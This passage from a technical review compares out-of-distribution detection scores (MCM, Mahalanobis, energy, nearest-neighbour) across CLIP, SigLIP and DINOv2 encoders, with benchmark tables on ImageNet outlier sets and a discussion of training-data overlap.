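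The scoring formula matters more here than the choice between names and images. The softmax and energy scores use the same probe and the same logits but differ by 10.2 points with ViT-B/16. The two text scores, MCM and the largest cosine, differ by 7.2 points. Text therefore leads by almost nine points if MCM is compared with the softmax score, but trails by almost nine if the largest cosine is compared with the energy score.

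Better classification does not guarantee better detection either. With ViT-L/14, the probe classifies 84.12% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 73.28% using the class names, but its softmax score still accepts 15.5 percentage points more outliers than MCM.

Class names work well when there are few ID images. MCM reaches an AUROC of 99.89% on Stanford Cars, which has about 40 training images per class. On Food-101, fine-tuning raised classification accuracy from 86.3% to 92.5%, but the softmax score's AUROC was nearly the same as MCM's (99.5% against 99.4%).

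### Similar classes and misleading backgrounds

Ming and colleagues also ran three harder tests. Two use ImageNet-10, ten ImageNet classes chosen to resemble those of CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-20, twenty classes similar to those in ImageNet-10. Each set serves as ID in one test and as OOD in the other. The third test uses Waterbirds, where the type of bird correlates with the background. Its outliers have the same water background as the ID images but show something else, such as a boat.

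| ID | Outliers | Mahalanobis AUROC / FPR95 | Softmax after fine-tuning AUROC / FPR95 | MCM AUROC / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | 85.60 / 78.32 | 98.31 / 9.38 | 98.71 / 5.00 |
| ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-10 | 89.94 / 43.03 | 97.70 / 12.51 | 98.09 / 12.91 |
| Waterbirds | Same background, other objects | 99.55 / 2.21 | 90.99 / 39.57 | 98.36 / 5.87 |

The abstract of their paper reports a gain of 13.1 points over "a common baseline with pure visual features" on a hard task, which is the gap between MCM and Mahalanobis in the first row. The softmax baseline, which also uses no text, is only 0.4 points behind MCM in that row and has a slightly lower FPR95 than MCM in the second. These tests therefore show that the Mahalanobis score fails on similar classes, but they give little evidence about vision-only scores in general. The table of hard tasks omits the energy score,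 which was the best vision-only score on ImageNet-1k.

On Waterbirds, however, Mahalanobis beats MCM. Ming and colleagues attribute the poor softmax result to training that exposes the classifier to the link between bird type and background, but they do not explain why Mahalanobis comes first. One possible reason is MCM's formula. Waterbirds has two classes, waterbird and landbird, so the score depends only on the difference between the image's cosine similarities to the two names. A boat can match both names poorly but one somewhat better than the other, and the score does not reflect how poor the match is.

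### Why the Mahalanobis score fails on CLIP features

Ming and colleagues attribute the score's poor results to the covariance matrix, whose inverse can be inaccurate when there are few samples and many classes. That is a problem for small datasets but a doubtful explanation for ImageNet-1k. The symmetric matrix for CLIP ViT-B/16's 512-dimensional embeddings has about 131,000 distinct entries, and 1.28 million images are plenty to estimate them. The score also did badly on ImageNet-10, which has only ten classes.

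*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) proposes a different cause, the varying length of the feature vectors. The Mahalanobis score assumes that the classes form Gaussian clouds of the same shape. If they did, high-dimensional feature vectors would have nearly equal lengths. Müller and Hein found that in most networks the lengths vary far more, both within classes and between them.

An invented two-dimensional example shows how feature length can mislead a distance-based detector. Suppose two classes have means at (10, 0) and (0, 10) and a variance of 1 in every direction. An ID image has features (18, 0). This vector points exactly towards its class mean but is unusually long, so its squared distance from that mean is 64. An outlier with features (3, 4) points between the two classes, but its squared distance from the nearer mean is only 45, so the detector ranks it as more typical than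 the ID image. Dividing every vector by its own length puts the ID image exactly on its class mean, at (1, 0), and the outlier at (0.6, 0.8), a squared distance of 0.4 from the nearer mean. The detector then correctly ranks the ID image as more typical.

Müller and Hein tested the effect on a Swin Transformer, a vision-only classifier, by changing the length of the outliers' features but not their direction. The detector accepted no outliers when they doubled the length and all of them when they halved it. Their remedy, normalising the features before computing the class means and covariance, lowered the average FPR95 of 44 ImageNet classifiers from 42.5% to 34.9%.

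Several of the 44 models started from CLIP-style pretraining. For one of these, a ViT-B/16, normalisation lowered the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 from 43.2% to 28.1%, compared with 35.6% for the nearest-neighbour score. For a ViT-L/14, it lowered the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 from 28.2% to 22.4%. These models had further supervised training as ImageNet classifiers, so the figures do not carry over directly to the frozen encoder that Ming and colleagues used. However, there is reason to expect the same problem in frozen CLIP, because its loss contains only cosines, which ignore length, so nothing in the training objective directly controls the length of an image's embedding.

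A second repair is the relative Mahalanobis score, which Adaloglou and colleagues tested on frozen CLIP features. This score subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all ID images, so anything unusual about an image that is unrelated to its class adds to both distances and largely cancels. On a ViT-G/14 trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion image-text pairs, this raised the AUROC on NINCO from 81.5% to 89.3%. Both versions use the same covariance estimate, so poor estimation cannot be the main cause of the failure, at least with that encoder.

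### Are distances between CLIP images reliable?

A nearest-neighbour score avoids the Gaussian assumption but depends on distances between images, and CLIP's loss never compares two images. Some researchers conclude that these distances are unreliable, a problem they call intra-modal misalignment.

The worry is geometrically plausible, because correctly matching two images to the same text constrains their similarity to each other very little. The dog photograph in the earlier worked example had a cosine of 0.26 with "dog", or an angle of about 75 degrees. Two photographs that each lie 75 degrees from the same text prototype can be anywhere from 0 to 150 degrees apart, so their cosine with each other can be anywhere from 1 to −0.86.

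*Cross the Gap* (2025) tests this with a CLIP ViT-B/32 on photographs of dogs and cats, keeping only the images that CLIP matches to the correct prompt, "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat". It then uses each dog image to search for similar images. If the distances between images matched their classes perfectly, every dog would rank above every cat, but the similarities of dog pairs and dog-cat pairs overlap.

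This test is more demanding than matching a prompt, which requires only that "dog" score higher than "cat" for each dog image. The search requires every dog image to be closer to the query than every cat image, even if the dog is on a beach and the cat is on the same sofa as the query dog. An encoder that records backgrounds as well as animals could fail it without being defective. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) lists the other evidence from earlier work, which is that images and texts form separate clusters and that results improve when text-based substitutes replace direct comparisons of images.

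For outlier detection, the results of Adaloglou and colleagues are evidence against a serious defect in comparing image embeddings with each other, at least in a very large model with ImageNet as ID. They scored each image by the cosine similarity between its ViT-G/14 embedding and that of the most similar ID training image, which requires neither labels nor text. This score came within a point of their version of MCM on two ImageNet benchmarks, but trailed it by 6.6 points with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as outliers.

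### Separating the value of images, names and labels

The next table compares scores from the same experiments, all using the ViT-G/14 encoder with ImageNet as ID. ImageNet-O has 2,000 images from ImageNet-21k classes outside ImageNet-1k.

| Score | ID images | ID labels | Class names | ImageNet-O | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Yes | No | No | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| MCM | No | No | Yes | 88.1 | 83.4 |
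| Pseudo-label probe, energy | Yes | No | Yes | 91.4 | 88.7 |
| Mahalanobis | Yes | Yes | No | 88.1 | 81.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Yes | Yes | No | 92.4 | 89.3 |
| Linear probe, softmax | Yes | Yes | No | 88.1 | 89.1 |
| Linear probe, energy | Yes | Yes | No | 92.9 | 90.4 |

Adaloglou and colleagues propose the pseudo-label probe. They give each unlabelled ID training image the class name that CLIP matches to it best, train a linear layer on the image features with these guessed labels, and apply the energy score to its output. The text encoder has no role after training.

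Unlabelled images alone and class names alone do about equally well. Combining them gains 3.3 points over MCM on ImageNet-O and 5.3 on NINCO, and true labels add only another 1.5 to 1.7 points. So the text encoder adds something when the image encoder is fixed, but in this table the class names are more useful for labelling ID images than as reference points for new images. A probe trained on only a few labelled images, with the energy score, gets 90.8% on ImageNet-O and 83.0% on NINCO, about the same as the class names alone.

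How far this holds for smaller CLIP models depends on which MCM result one uses. Ming and colleagues report an AUROC of 94.61% on iNaturalist for MCM with ViT-B/16, but Adaloglou and colleagues got 89.55% in their replication. They say the original used different CLIP weights. A different softmax temperature could also produce such a gap, because the temperature affects how MCM ranks images. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) reports 94.63% for MCM with a ViT-B/16, in line with the original.

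On the four standard outlier sets, Adaloglou and colleagues' linear probe with the energy score averages 90.6% for ViT-B/16, about the same as the 90.8% originally reported for MCM. For ViT-L/14, it averages 92.7%, about a point above MCM's 91.5%. On NINCO, the probe beats the 2023 study's own replication of MCM by 6.8 to 7.9 points for all four encoders.

### A newer encoder and cleaner outlier sets

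Class names do better in a 2025 comparison. *ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues, 2025) used a CLIP ViT-H trained on filtered web data and six outlier sets that overlap little with ImageNet's classes. They include Textures43, a cleaned selection of 43 Textures categories, and OpenImage-O, drawn from the Open Images collection.

| Outlier set | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | MCM | Pseudo-label probe |
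|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 85.22 | 89.25 | 88.78 | 91.80 |
| ImageNet-O | 91.37 | 92.18 | 91.30 | 93.30 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 90.72 | 89.53 | 89.65 | 90.01 |
| Textures43 | 94.76 | 90.61 | 91.75 | 94.79 |
| OpenImage-O | 91.01 | 94.32 | 96.64 | 97.87 |
| iNaturalist | 87.20 | 91.58 | 96.62 | 98.94 |
| Average | 90.05 | 91.25 | 92.46 | 94.45 |

MCM leads the relative Mahalanobis score by 1.2 points on average, and the whole lead comes from OpenImage-O and iNaturalist. Over the other four sets, Mahalanobis averages 90.5%, and relative Mahalanobis and MCM both average 90.4%. The table leaves out the linear probe with true labels and the energy score, which was the strongest vision-only score in the earlier studies. It is also unclear whether the class means for the Mahalanobis scores came from true labels or from CLIP's predictions, because the table lists these scores among methods that need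 the class names.

The relative Mahalanobis score has almost the same AUROC on NINCO in both studies, 89.3% with the ViT-G and 89.25% with the ViT-H. The gap between the image and text scores narrowed because MCM, the text score, rose from 83.4% to 88.8%. The newer encoder may align images with class names better, or the softmax temperature may differ between the studies. In 2025 the team set it to a tenth of each model's training temperature.

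### Text scores that use more than the class names

The strongest text-based detectors of 2025 also draw on images. ClusterMine, for example, does not need the ID class names. It groups unlabelled ID images into 4,000 clusters by their CLIP features, then names each cluster by a vote across its images, choosing from about 79,000 WordNet nouns and adjectives. The chosen names serve as the ID classes and all other words as outlier names. An image's score is the share of the softmax that falls on the ID names. ClusterMine averages 94.56% on the six sets, level with the pseudo-label probe.

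Adding outlier names without using images did not help on these sets. NegLabel, which picks WordNet words that are unlike the ID class names, averaged 89.3% with its original 10,000 words and 92.27% with 40,000, both below MCM. *OODD* (2025) reports that NegLabel beats MCM by 3.4 points on the standard four sets with a ViT-B/16. OODD's own method, which builds a dictionary as test images arrive, raised MCM's AUROC on iNaturalist from 94.61% to 99.36% but lowered it on Places, the most contaminated set, from 89.77% to 87.10%.

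Meza De la Jara and colleagues keep MCM's class names but also use the image encoder's earlier layers, whereas MCM uses only the output of the last layer. They pass the features of the earlier layers through CLIP's final projection, compute an MCM score for each layer and average the scores over a selected group of layers. They select the group whose averaged scores on unlabelled ID images are most concentrated.

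Single earlier layers rarely did better than the last one, but combining layers raised ViT-B/16's average AUROC on the standard four sets from 90.83% to 93.54% and lowered its FPR95 from 42.27% to 30.70%. AUROC rose from 86.18% to 94.84% on Textures but fell from 92.57% to 89.69% on SUN. The new average AUROC is 1.3 points above the 92.26% that Ming and colleagues reported for the linear probe with the energy score. Text is therefore ahead again on this encoder, but the probe used only the last layer. The 2018 Mahalanobis detector originally used features from lower layers too, and Müller and Hein note that researchers have since moved to using only the final features.

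## Do vision-only models trained on web-scale data close the gap?

If captions are the reason CLIP's image features are good for outlier detection, an encoder trained on a similarly large set of web images without captions should do worse. Meta's DINOv2, the best-known encoder of this kind, does better on average than CLIP's MCM score when it can compare test images with ID training images. However, MCM needs no ID images, and Meta chose DINOv2's training images for their similarity to standard datasets. Both differences weaken this evidence against the language explanation.

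### Broad pretraining before web-scale vision models

Vision-only detectors had already gained a lot from broad pretraining by 2021. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan took Vision Transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the outliers. AUROC rose to more than 96%, from about 85% for the best earlier method. ImageNet-21k has about 14 million images, each labeled with a WordNet category and no caption. The result therefore shows that a detector can do well without sentences, but not whether it can do so without any verbal categories.

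The same holds when ImageNet-1k is the in-distribution dataset. Adaloglou and colleagues trained linear probes on three encoders pretrained on ImageNet-21k and applied the energy score. AUROC on NINCO was 95.2% to 95.9%, compared with 90.4% for the same kind of probe on a CLIP ViT-G trained on two billion image-text pairs. On ImageNet-O, the three encoders reached 94.9% to 95.8%, and CLIP reached 92.9%.

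So 14 million labelled images produced better features for these tests than two billion captioned ones. However, the ImageNet-O figures are suspect because that set's images come from ImageNet-21k. The three encoders may have trained on the same photographs, correctly labelled, that they later had to reject. NINCO is a cleaner test, though ImageNet-21k could still contain other images of NINCO's classes.

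### DINOv2 against CLIP and SigLIP

DINOv2 learns by self-supervision, which means that its training task comes from the images themselves, without labels. The network is trained to give similar features to different crops of the same image and to predict the features of hidden patches.

*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) compared six pretrained ViT-B encoders without adapting any of them to ImageNet-1k, the in-distribution dataset. Three were trained on images alone: the original DINO, DINOv2 and MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden patches. The other three were trained on image-text pairs: OpenAI's CLIP, the open reimplementation OpenCLIP, and SigLIP, which uses a different matching loss.

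Zhao and colleagues used the nearest-neighbour score for the vision-only encoders. For each image-text encoder, they reported the best result from four scores: maximum softmax probability, largest logit, energy and nearest neighbour. On the four standard outlier sets, DINOv2 had an average FPR95 of 29.27%, and SigLIP had 54.23%. On ImageNet-O and NINCO together, the figures were 8.9% for DINOv2 and 77.17% for SigLIP.

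Picking the best of four scores after seeing the results favours the image-text encoders. Nearest neighbour was one of the four, so SigLIP cannot have done better than 54.23% with the same score and ID images as DINOv2. The score and access to ID images therefore do not explain the gap between the two models.

However, the four did not include MCM, which has an average FPR95 of 42.74% with CLIP ViT-B/16, well below SigLIP's best. MCM is therefore the fairer comparison for DINOv2. The next table gives FPR95 for each outlier set, using figures from Zhao and colleagues. It averages SUN and Places because their table swaps MCM's results for these two sets. NegPrompt is a CLIP-based method that uses ID data to learn prompts describing what an image is not.

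| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN and Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k model, nearest neighbour | 7.3 | 52.4 | 39.9 | 38.0 | 91.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, MCM | 30.9 | 41.1 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 90.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, NegPrompt | 6.3 | 25.2 | 35.2 | 23.0 | 94.8 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14, energy | 13.2 | 64.1 | 66.4 | 52.0 | 86.8 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14, nearest neighbour | 3.0 | 39.4 | 35.3 | 29.3 | 92.7 |

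DINOv2 leads MCM by 13.5 points in FPR95 but only 1.9 points in AUROC. Almost all of the FPR95 lead comes from iNaturalist and Textures. On the two scene datasets, DINOv2 is 1.8 points better in FPR95 and about one point worse in AUROC.

### How much of the lead comes from the ID images?

The first row of the table applies the nearest-neighbour score to a model trained on ImageNet-1k alone. This helps to separate the effect of web-scale training from the effect of the ID training images, which MCM does not use.

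That model already beats MCM by 4.7 points of average FPR95, with no web data and no captions. On iNaturalist it accepts 7.3% of outliers and MCM accepts 30.9%, so most of DINOv2's lead there doesn't depend on web-scale pretraining. The same is true of Textures. DINOv2's features make the biggest difference on SUN and Places, where they lower the ImageNet model's error rate by 13 points, to roughly MCM's level. (The two vision-only models differ in more than their training data. The ImageNet model classifies 75.1% of ImageNet images correctly and DINOv2 classifies 81.7%.)

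The choice of score matters for DINOv2 as much as it did for CLIP. With the energy score, DINOv2 accepts 52.0% of outliers, which is worse than both MCM and the ImageNet model with nearest neighbours.

CLIP's image encoder also has a stronger vision-only result than Zhao and colleagues' table suggests. They list an FPR95 of 56.55% for the energy score on CLIP, with identical entries for Places and Textures, which looks like a copying error. Ming and colleagues got 35.92% for the energy score with a linear probe on a CLIP model of the same size. DINOv2 beats that result by 6.7 points of FPR95 and 0.4 points of AUROC. Both detectors in this comparison use ID images, and the probe also uses labels, so DINOv2's features are somewhat better here for outlier detection, but by a smaller margin than in the headline comparison.

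The difference shrinks further when both encoders are trained further on ID images. Zhao and colleagues' own method replaces the last layer with several specialised copies, each trained on a group of related classes. With ImageNet-1k as ID, its average FPR95 is 17.01% on DINOv2 and 20.02% on CLIP. With a 100-class subset as ID, CLIP is slightly ahead, at 7.40% against 8.10%. The CLIP version also uses text in its score, so these figures don't compare the encoders alone.

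Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison of pretrained encoders on Open Images, a large collection of labelled photographs, to check that the result did not depend on ImageNet. They used 1,000 random classes as the in-distribution (ID) data. They drew one group of outliers from another 1,000 random classes, and a harder group from classes that share a broader WordNet category with the ID classes.

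| Detector | Random outlier classes, FPR95 | Related outlier classes, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k model, nearest neighbour | 15.01 | 33.24 |
| CLIP, MCM | 23.34 | 45.01 |
| DINOv2, nearest neighbour | 8.16 | 17.23 |

When both models use the same score, DINOv2 accepts about half as many outliers as the ImageNet model, so the web-scale features help here regardless of the reference images. MCM again does worse than both. Zhao and colleagues suggest that CLIP loses fine visual detail because a caption describes only the image as a whole, whereas DINOv2 has to predict individual patches. The result on related classes is consistent with this explanation but cannot confirm it, because the experiment varied both the training data and the training task.

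### Independent results support part of the finding

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested a much larger DINOv2 model, with 1.1 billion parameters, using a linear probe and 21 scores. The best score on each set gave an FPR95 of 0.9% on iNaturalist and 25.4% on Textures, broadly in line with Zhao and colleagues. The results differed from theirs on the two harder sets, where the best FPR95 was 30.6% on ImageNet-O and 29.3% on NINCO, even though the 21 scores included nearest neighbours.

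Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, used a DINOv2 model of the same size as Zhao and colleagues. Their score breaks an image's features into a small number of active components and measures how far their pattern is from the usual one for the predicted class. It gave an FPR95 of 7.2% on iNaturalist and 32.4% on Textures, but 44.7% on NINCO and 80.1% on SSB-hard, the two near-outlier sets in *OpenOOD v1.5*. Oh and colleagues say the literature has no comprehensive DINOv2 results for this benchmark.

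If 8.9% is a plain average of the FPR95 on ImageNet-O and NINCO, neither value can exceed 17.8%. Both independent results on NINCO are far higher, one with a model more than ten times as large. These results used different scores and test settings, so they are not exact replications, but the gap is too wide to rely much on the 8.9%.

DINOv2 probably still beats plain CLIP on the hard sets. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran MCM on eight image-text models, most newer and larger than CLIP ViT-B/16, and got an average FPR95 of 60.8% on ImageNet-O and 60.9% on NINCO. Against those averages, DINOv2 leads by about 30 points, compared with its 68-point lead over SigLIP in the original comparison.

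### How the developers chose DINOv2's training images

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) built DINOv2's training set, LVD-142M, from about 1.2 billion web images and a list of curated datasets. The list included ImageNet-22k (also called ImageNet-21k), the ImageNet-1k training set and several fine-grained recognition datasets. The researchers embedded every image with an earlier self-supervised network and kept the web images closest to the curated ones. LVD-142M has 142 million images and includes ImageNet-22k itself.

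This procedure makes DINOv2 a poor example of a model without exposure to the outliers. All three kinds of exposure are possible:

- **Image overlap.** ImageNet-O's photographs come from ImageNet-21k, so many of them are probably in the training data. The developers removed near-copies of the test images in their own benchmarks, but ImageNet-O was not designed as one of those classification tests.
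- **Concept exposure.** ImageNet-22k includes many categories that lie just outside ImageNet-1k. The training data contain these concepts as images without names.
- **Domain exposure.** The list of curated datasets included the texture collection behind the Textures outliers and SUN397, a set of scenes from the same database as the SUN outliers. The developers therefore searched the web for images similar to two of the standard four outlier sets.

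CLIP's developers also steered their data collection towards ImageNet's class names, so neither CLIP nor DINOv2 can show how a model performs on concepts missing from its training data. Comparing them tests what captions add for models that have already seen a wide range of concepts. The comparison is loose because CLIP learned from 400 million images and DINOv2 from 142 million that were chosen more carefully.

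### DINOv3 and SigLIP 2

Newer encoders give similar results. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 on existing outlier sets and on one of their own. Meta's DINOv3 has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.7 billion images. The version of SigLIP 2 they tested has 1.9 billion parameters.

Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of images mistakenly included in ImageNet's validation set. Annotators found 655 that show an identifiable object outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) labeled "electric ray". Because these images went through the same collection process as the rest of ImageNet, differences in photographic style give a detector little help.

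The next table gives FPR95 in percent. For each vision-only model, it shows the best of 21 scores on each set. This favours these models, because nobody could choose the score this way in practice. The last two rows average the eight image-text models. The "other words" in the final row are WordNet terms and near neighbours of each ImageNet class that GPT-5.4 generated.

| Detector | NINCO | ImageNet-O | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
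|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k only | 59.4 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 80.2 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 24.2 | 31.9 | 33.5 | 69.0 |
| DINOv2, 1.1 billion parameters | 29.3 | 30.6 | 40.7 | 68.7 |
| DINOv3, 6.7 billion parameters | 18.1 | 30.6 | 38.4 | 64.4 |
| Image-text models, MCM | 60.9 | 60.8 | 65.7 | 79.7 |
| Image-text models, ID names and other words | 40.7 | 47.6 | 53.6 | 58.8 |

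The image-text models with MCM do about as well as a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k alone, and far worse than any of the broadly pretrained vision models. Size and web-scale training don't fully explain the vision models' success. The ViT-B/16, with 87 million parameters, beats the largest DINOv2 on two of the four sets and practically ties with it on the other two. It learned from ImageNet-21k's labels, which include classes outside ImageNet-1k, and then trained further on ImageNet-1k, while the DINO models stayed frozen beneath a linear probe.

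The average across image-text models hides the progress of the newest ones. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the original CLIP ViT-B/16 had an FPR95 of 87.0% and an AUROC of 69.1% with the best of seven scoring methods that use no outlier words. SigLIP 2 had 71.8% and 81.0%. DINOv3 had the same AUROC as SigLIP 2 and a lower FPR95, 64.4%, but it had more information about the task because it needed a probe trained on 1.28 million labelled images. EVA02-L, a vision-only classifier further trained on the labels of ImageNet-21k and ImageNet-1k, had a higher AUROC than both, 84.2%.

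Unlike reference images, text also lets a user describe outliers without collecting any. When Rozumnyi and colleagues gave SigLIP 2 about 19,600 generated names of things that resemble ImageNet classes, its FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k fell to 51.3%, well below DINOv3's. When they supplied the correct names of the 522 outlier classes, it fell to 6.0%. No real detector would have those names, but the experiment shows that SigLIP 2's image features contain enough information to separate most of the outliers, and that a detector uses this information poorly when it has only the ID class names.

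How much extra words help depends on the outliers. The generated names and WordNet terms together lowered the image-text models' average FPR95 on NINCO by about 20 points from MCM's 60.9%, but the models still accepted more outliers than DINOv2 did. De la Jara and colleagues compared CLIP ViT-B with SigLIP 2 and Meta's PE-Core at the same size, using five scores that need no outside vocabulary. The best score changed with the encoder in 7 of 13 test settings. Giving every encoder the score that suits CLIP could therefore put SigLIP 2 at a disadvantage.

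### The same architecture with different pretraining

Rozumnyi and colleagues' supplementary results include a more controlled comparison. Several of their models are ViT-B/16 networks fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k with 384×384-pixel inputs, and they differ mainly in their training before fine-tuning. The figures are for Fi-ImageNet-1k, again with the best of 21 scores.

| Pretraining before ImageNet-1k | ImageNet accuracy | FPR95 | AUROC |
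|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 | 79.7 | 74.6 |
| CLIP, 400 million pairs | 89.1 | 77.1 | 78.4 |
| CLIP, two billion pairs | 89.6 | 77.1 | 78.9 |
| CLIP, 400 million pairs, then ImageNet-12k | 89.7 | 73.9 | 81.0 |
| CLIP, two billion pairs, then ImageNet-12k | 89.8 | 73.4 | 81.1 |
| ImageNet-21k labels | 89.3 | 69.0 | 81.4 |

Pretraining on captions raised classification accuracy about as much as pretraining on ImageNet-21k did, but it helped much less with rejecting outliers, lowering FPR95 by 2.6 points, compared with 10.7 points for ImageNet-21k. Adding a stage of training on ImageNet-12k, a labelled subset of about 12,000 classes, lowered CLIP's FPR95 by another three to four points and hardly changed its accuracy.

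Explicit labels for neighbouring classes may teach the network to separate them from the ID classes more reliably than captions do. Fine-tuning may also have damaged CLIP's features more than the other models' features. Adaloglou and colleagues found that fine-tuned CLIP models usually detect outliers less well than frozen ones with a linear probe. With 655 outliers, each FPR95 has a standard error of almost two points, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain. The eight-point gap between ImageNet-21k and CLIP pretraining is harder to attribute to chance.

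### The same images with and without captions

The cleanest test would be to train two encoders on identical images, one with captions and one without, and compare their outlier detection using the same score. The two best-known experiments of this kind measured recognition instead, so they provide only indirect evidence about outlier detection.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) asked in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP* why CLIP loses less accuracy than ImageNet classifiers when images change in style, for example from photographs to sketches. Papers on this topic often call such images out-of-distribution, but they still belong to the ID classes, so the task is to classify them, not reject them. Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, its variety, language during training, language at test time, and the contrastive loss.

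"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" (Fang et al., 2022) tests five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: training set size, training distribution, language supervision during training, language supervision at test time, and the contrastive loss. In one experiment, a CLIP-style model was trained on several hundred thousand ImageNet images paired with their original Flickr text. It was no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet, so adding captions to the same images did not reproduce CLIP's advantage. In another, an image-only model trained on a web collection and then fine-tuned on ImageNet was roughly as robust as a CLIP model trained on the same collection. The paper concludes that the variety of the training images was the main cause and that the other four factors contributed little or nothing.

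If the same were true of outlier detection, the feature explanation or the exposure explanation would account for most of CLIP's advantage. The inference is uncertain because the two tasks need different features. A classifier that recognises a sketched dog needs features that ignore style, whereas a detector that rejects a wolf needs features that preserve small differences between animals. More varied training images could help the classifier but do little for the detector.

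Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) made the comparison at a much larger scale in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*. They trained self-supervised encoders and CLIP encoders on the same two billion web images, using captions only for CLIP. They mainly tested the encoders on answering questions about pictures, where earlier image-only encoders had lagged behind CLIP. As model size increased, up to seven billion parameters, the image-only models improved more than the CLIP models and matched CLIP on many of the tests.

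Their result makes it doubtful that captions are necessary for strong general-purpose features, at least in very large models. It does not show whether encoders trained with and without captions are equally good at rejecting outliers. Applying a nearest-neighbour score to both, with the same ID images, would test that directly. That test would not cover MCM, which a model trained without text cannot use unless someone trains a text encoder to match it.

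## Within the CLIP family, does model size or training data matter more?

Using a large CLIP model instead of a medium-sized one improves outlier detection about as much as switching to a better source of training pairs. Adding more pairs from the same source usually helps less. These findings come from comparing existing models, which have roughly the same language supervision but often differ in several other ways. Detection also closely follows classification accuracy in these models, so a better detection score is not by itself evidence that exposure during pretraining caused the improvement.

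### Larger models trained on the same pairs

OpenAI released CLIP in several sizes, all trained on the same private collection of 400 million image-text pairs, called WebImageText (WIT). In a name such as ViT-B/16, B stands for Base (L for Large), and 16 is the width in pixels of the patches the network divides an image into.

Ming and colleagues found that moving MCM from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 lowered its average FPR95 on the standard four outlier sets from 42.74% to 38.17%. ImageNet accuracy rose by 6.3 points, to 73.3%. Most of the detection gain came from the scene datasets, SUN and Places, where FPR95 fell by 8.6 and 9.3 points. It fell by only 2.5 points on iNaturalist.

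On Textures the larger model did worse, with AUROC falling from 86.11% to 84.88%. The energy score on a linear probe improved on the same images, from 88.09% to 89.64%, so the drop must come from how the larger model matches textures with class names, not from its image features. The larger model may recognise more of the ImageNet objects that contaminate Textures, although these would also mislead the probe.

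Architecture made little difference at a similar size. RN50x4, a CLIP model with a convolutional image encoder and 178 million parameters, averaged 89.97% AUROC, compared with 90.77% for ViT-B/16, which has 150 million parameters. Nearly all of that gap comes from iNaturalist, and the two models are within 0.3 points on the other three datasets.

Other detectors also benefit from larger encoders. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026), whose method adds outlier names to the class names, reports better results with more powerful CLIP encoders. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that size also helps DINOv3, which is trained without captions, with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as outliers.

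However, it does not remove the hardest errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested 54 models spanning nine architectures and six kinds of pretraining. Even with a very large DINOv2 model, the best method made many errors on near outliers, partly because the features did not distinguish them from ID images.

### Accuracy and detection rise together

The largest comparisons of CLIP models come from one research group. In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) tested 51 zero-shot CLIP models, 32 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet and 127 other ImageNet models. They used ImageNet as the ID dataset and took outliers from the standard four sets and ImageNet-O. The CLIP models were trained on either OpenAI's WIT or versions of the public LAION data with 80 million to two billion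 pairs.

Their extended study, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), expanded the sample to 84 zero-shot and 44 fine-tuned CLIP models and added NINCO as an outlier set. The added models include 25 trained on subsets of CommonPool, another public web collection, and many of these have low or middling accuracy.

Both studies scored the zero-shot models with MCM and plotted detection performance against ImageNet accuracy. Among models trained on the same source, the more accurate ones detected better, and Tu and colleagues call this correlation strong. NINCO gave the same result. The correlation was weaker for the ImageNet models, and there was no clear one for the fine-tuned CLIP models. The choice of score may explain part of this difference, because the ImageNet and fine-tuned models were scored with the maximum softmax probability, which did much worse than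 the energy score on CLIP's own features.

The extended study also reports rounded results for 14 zero-shot models trained on LAION, CommonPool and other web collections. It gives each model's accuracy, averaged over ImageNet and six variants such as sketches, and its AUROC, averaged over six outlier sets. The Pearson correlation between the two, calculated from these figures, is 0.98, where 1 would put all the models on a straight line. Without two weak CommonPool models, it drops to 0.95. Both correlations are rough estimates because there are few models and the values are rounded. They also combine models from several data sources, whereas the studies' main claim is about models from a single source.

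### Which source, and how much of it

Models trained on WIT and models trained on LAION follow two separate trends. At the same ImageNet accuracy, the WIT models were better detectors on three of the five outlier sets in the first study. Tu and colleagues conclude that the source of the data affects detection more than its quantity.

The next table compares two architectures across five training sets, using the extended study's figures (in percent). The MetaCLIP set contains web pairs selected and balanced using metadata, and DFN-2B contains web pairs filtered by a network trained on high-quality data.

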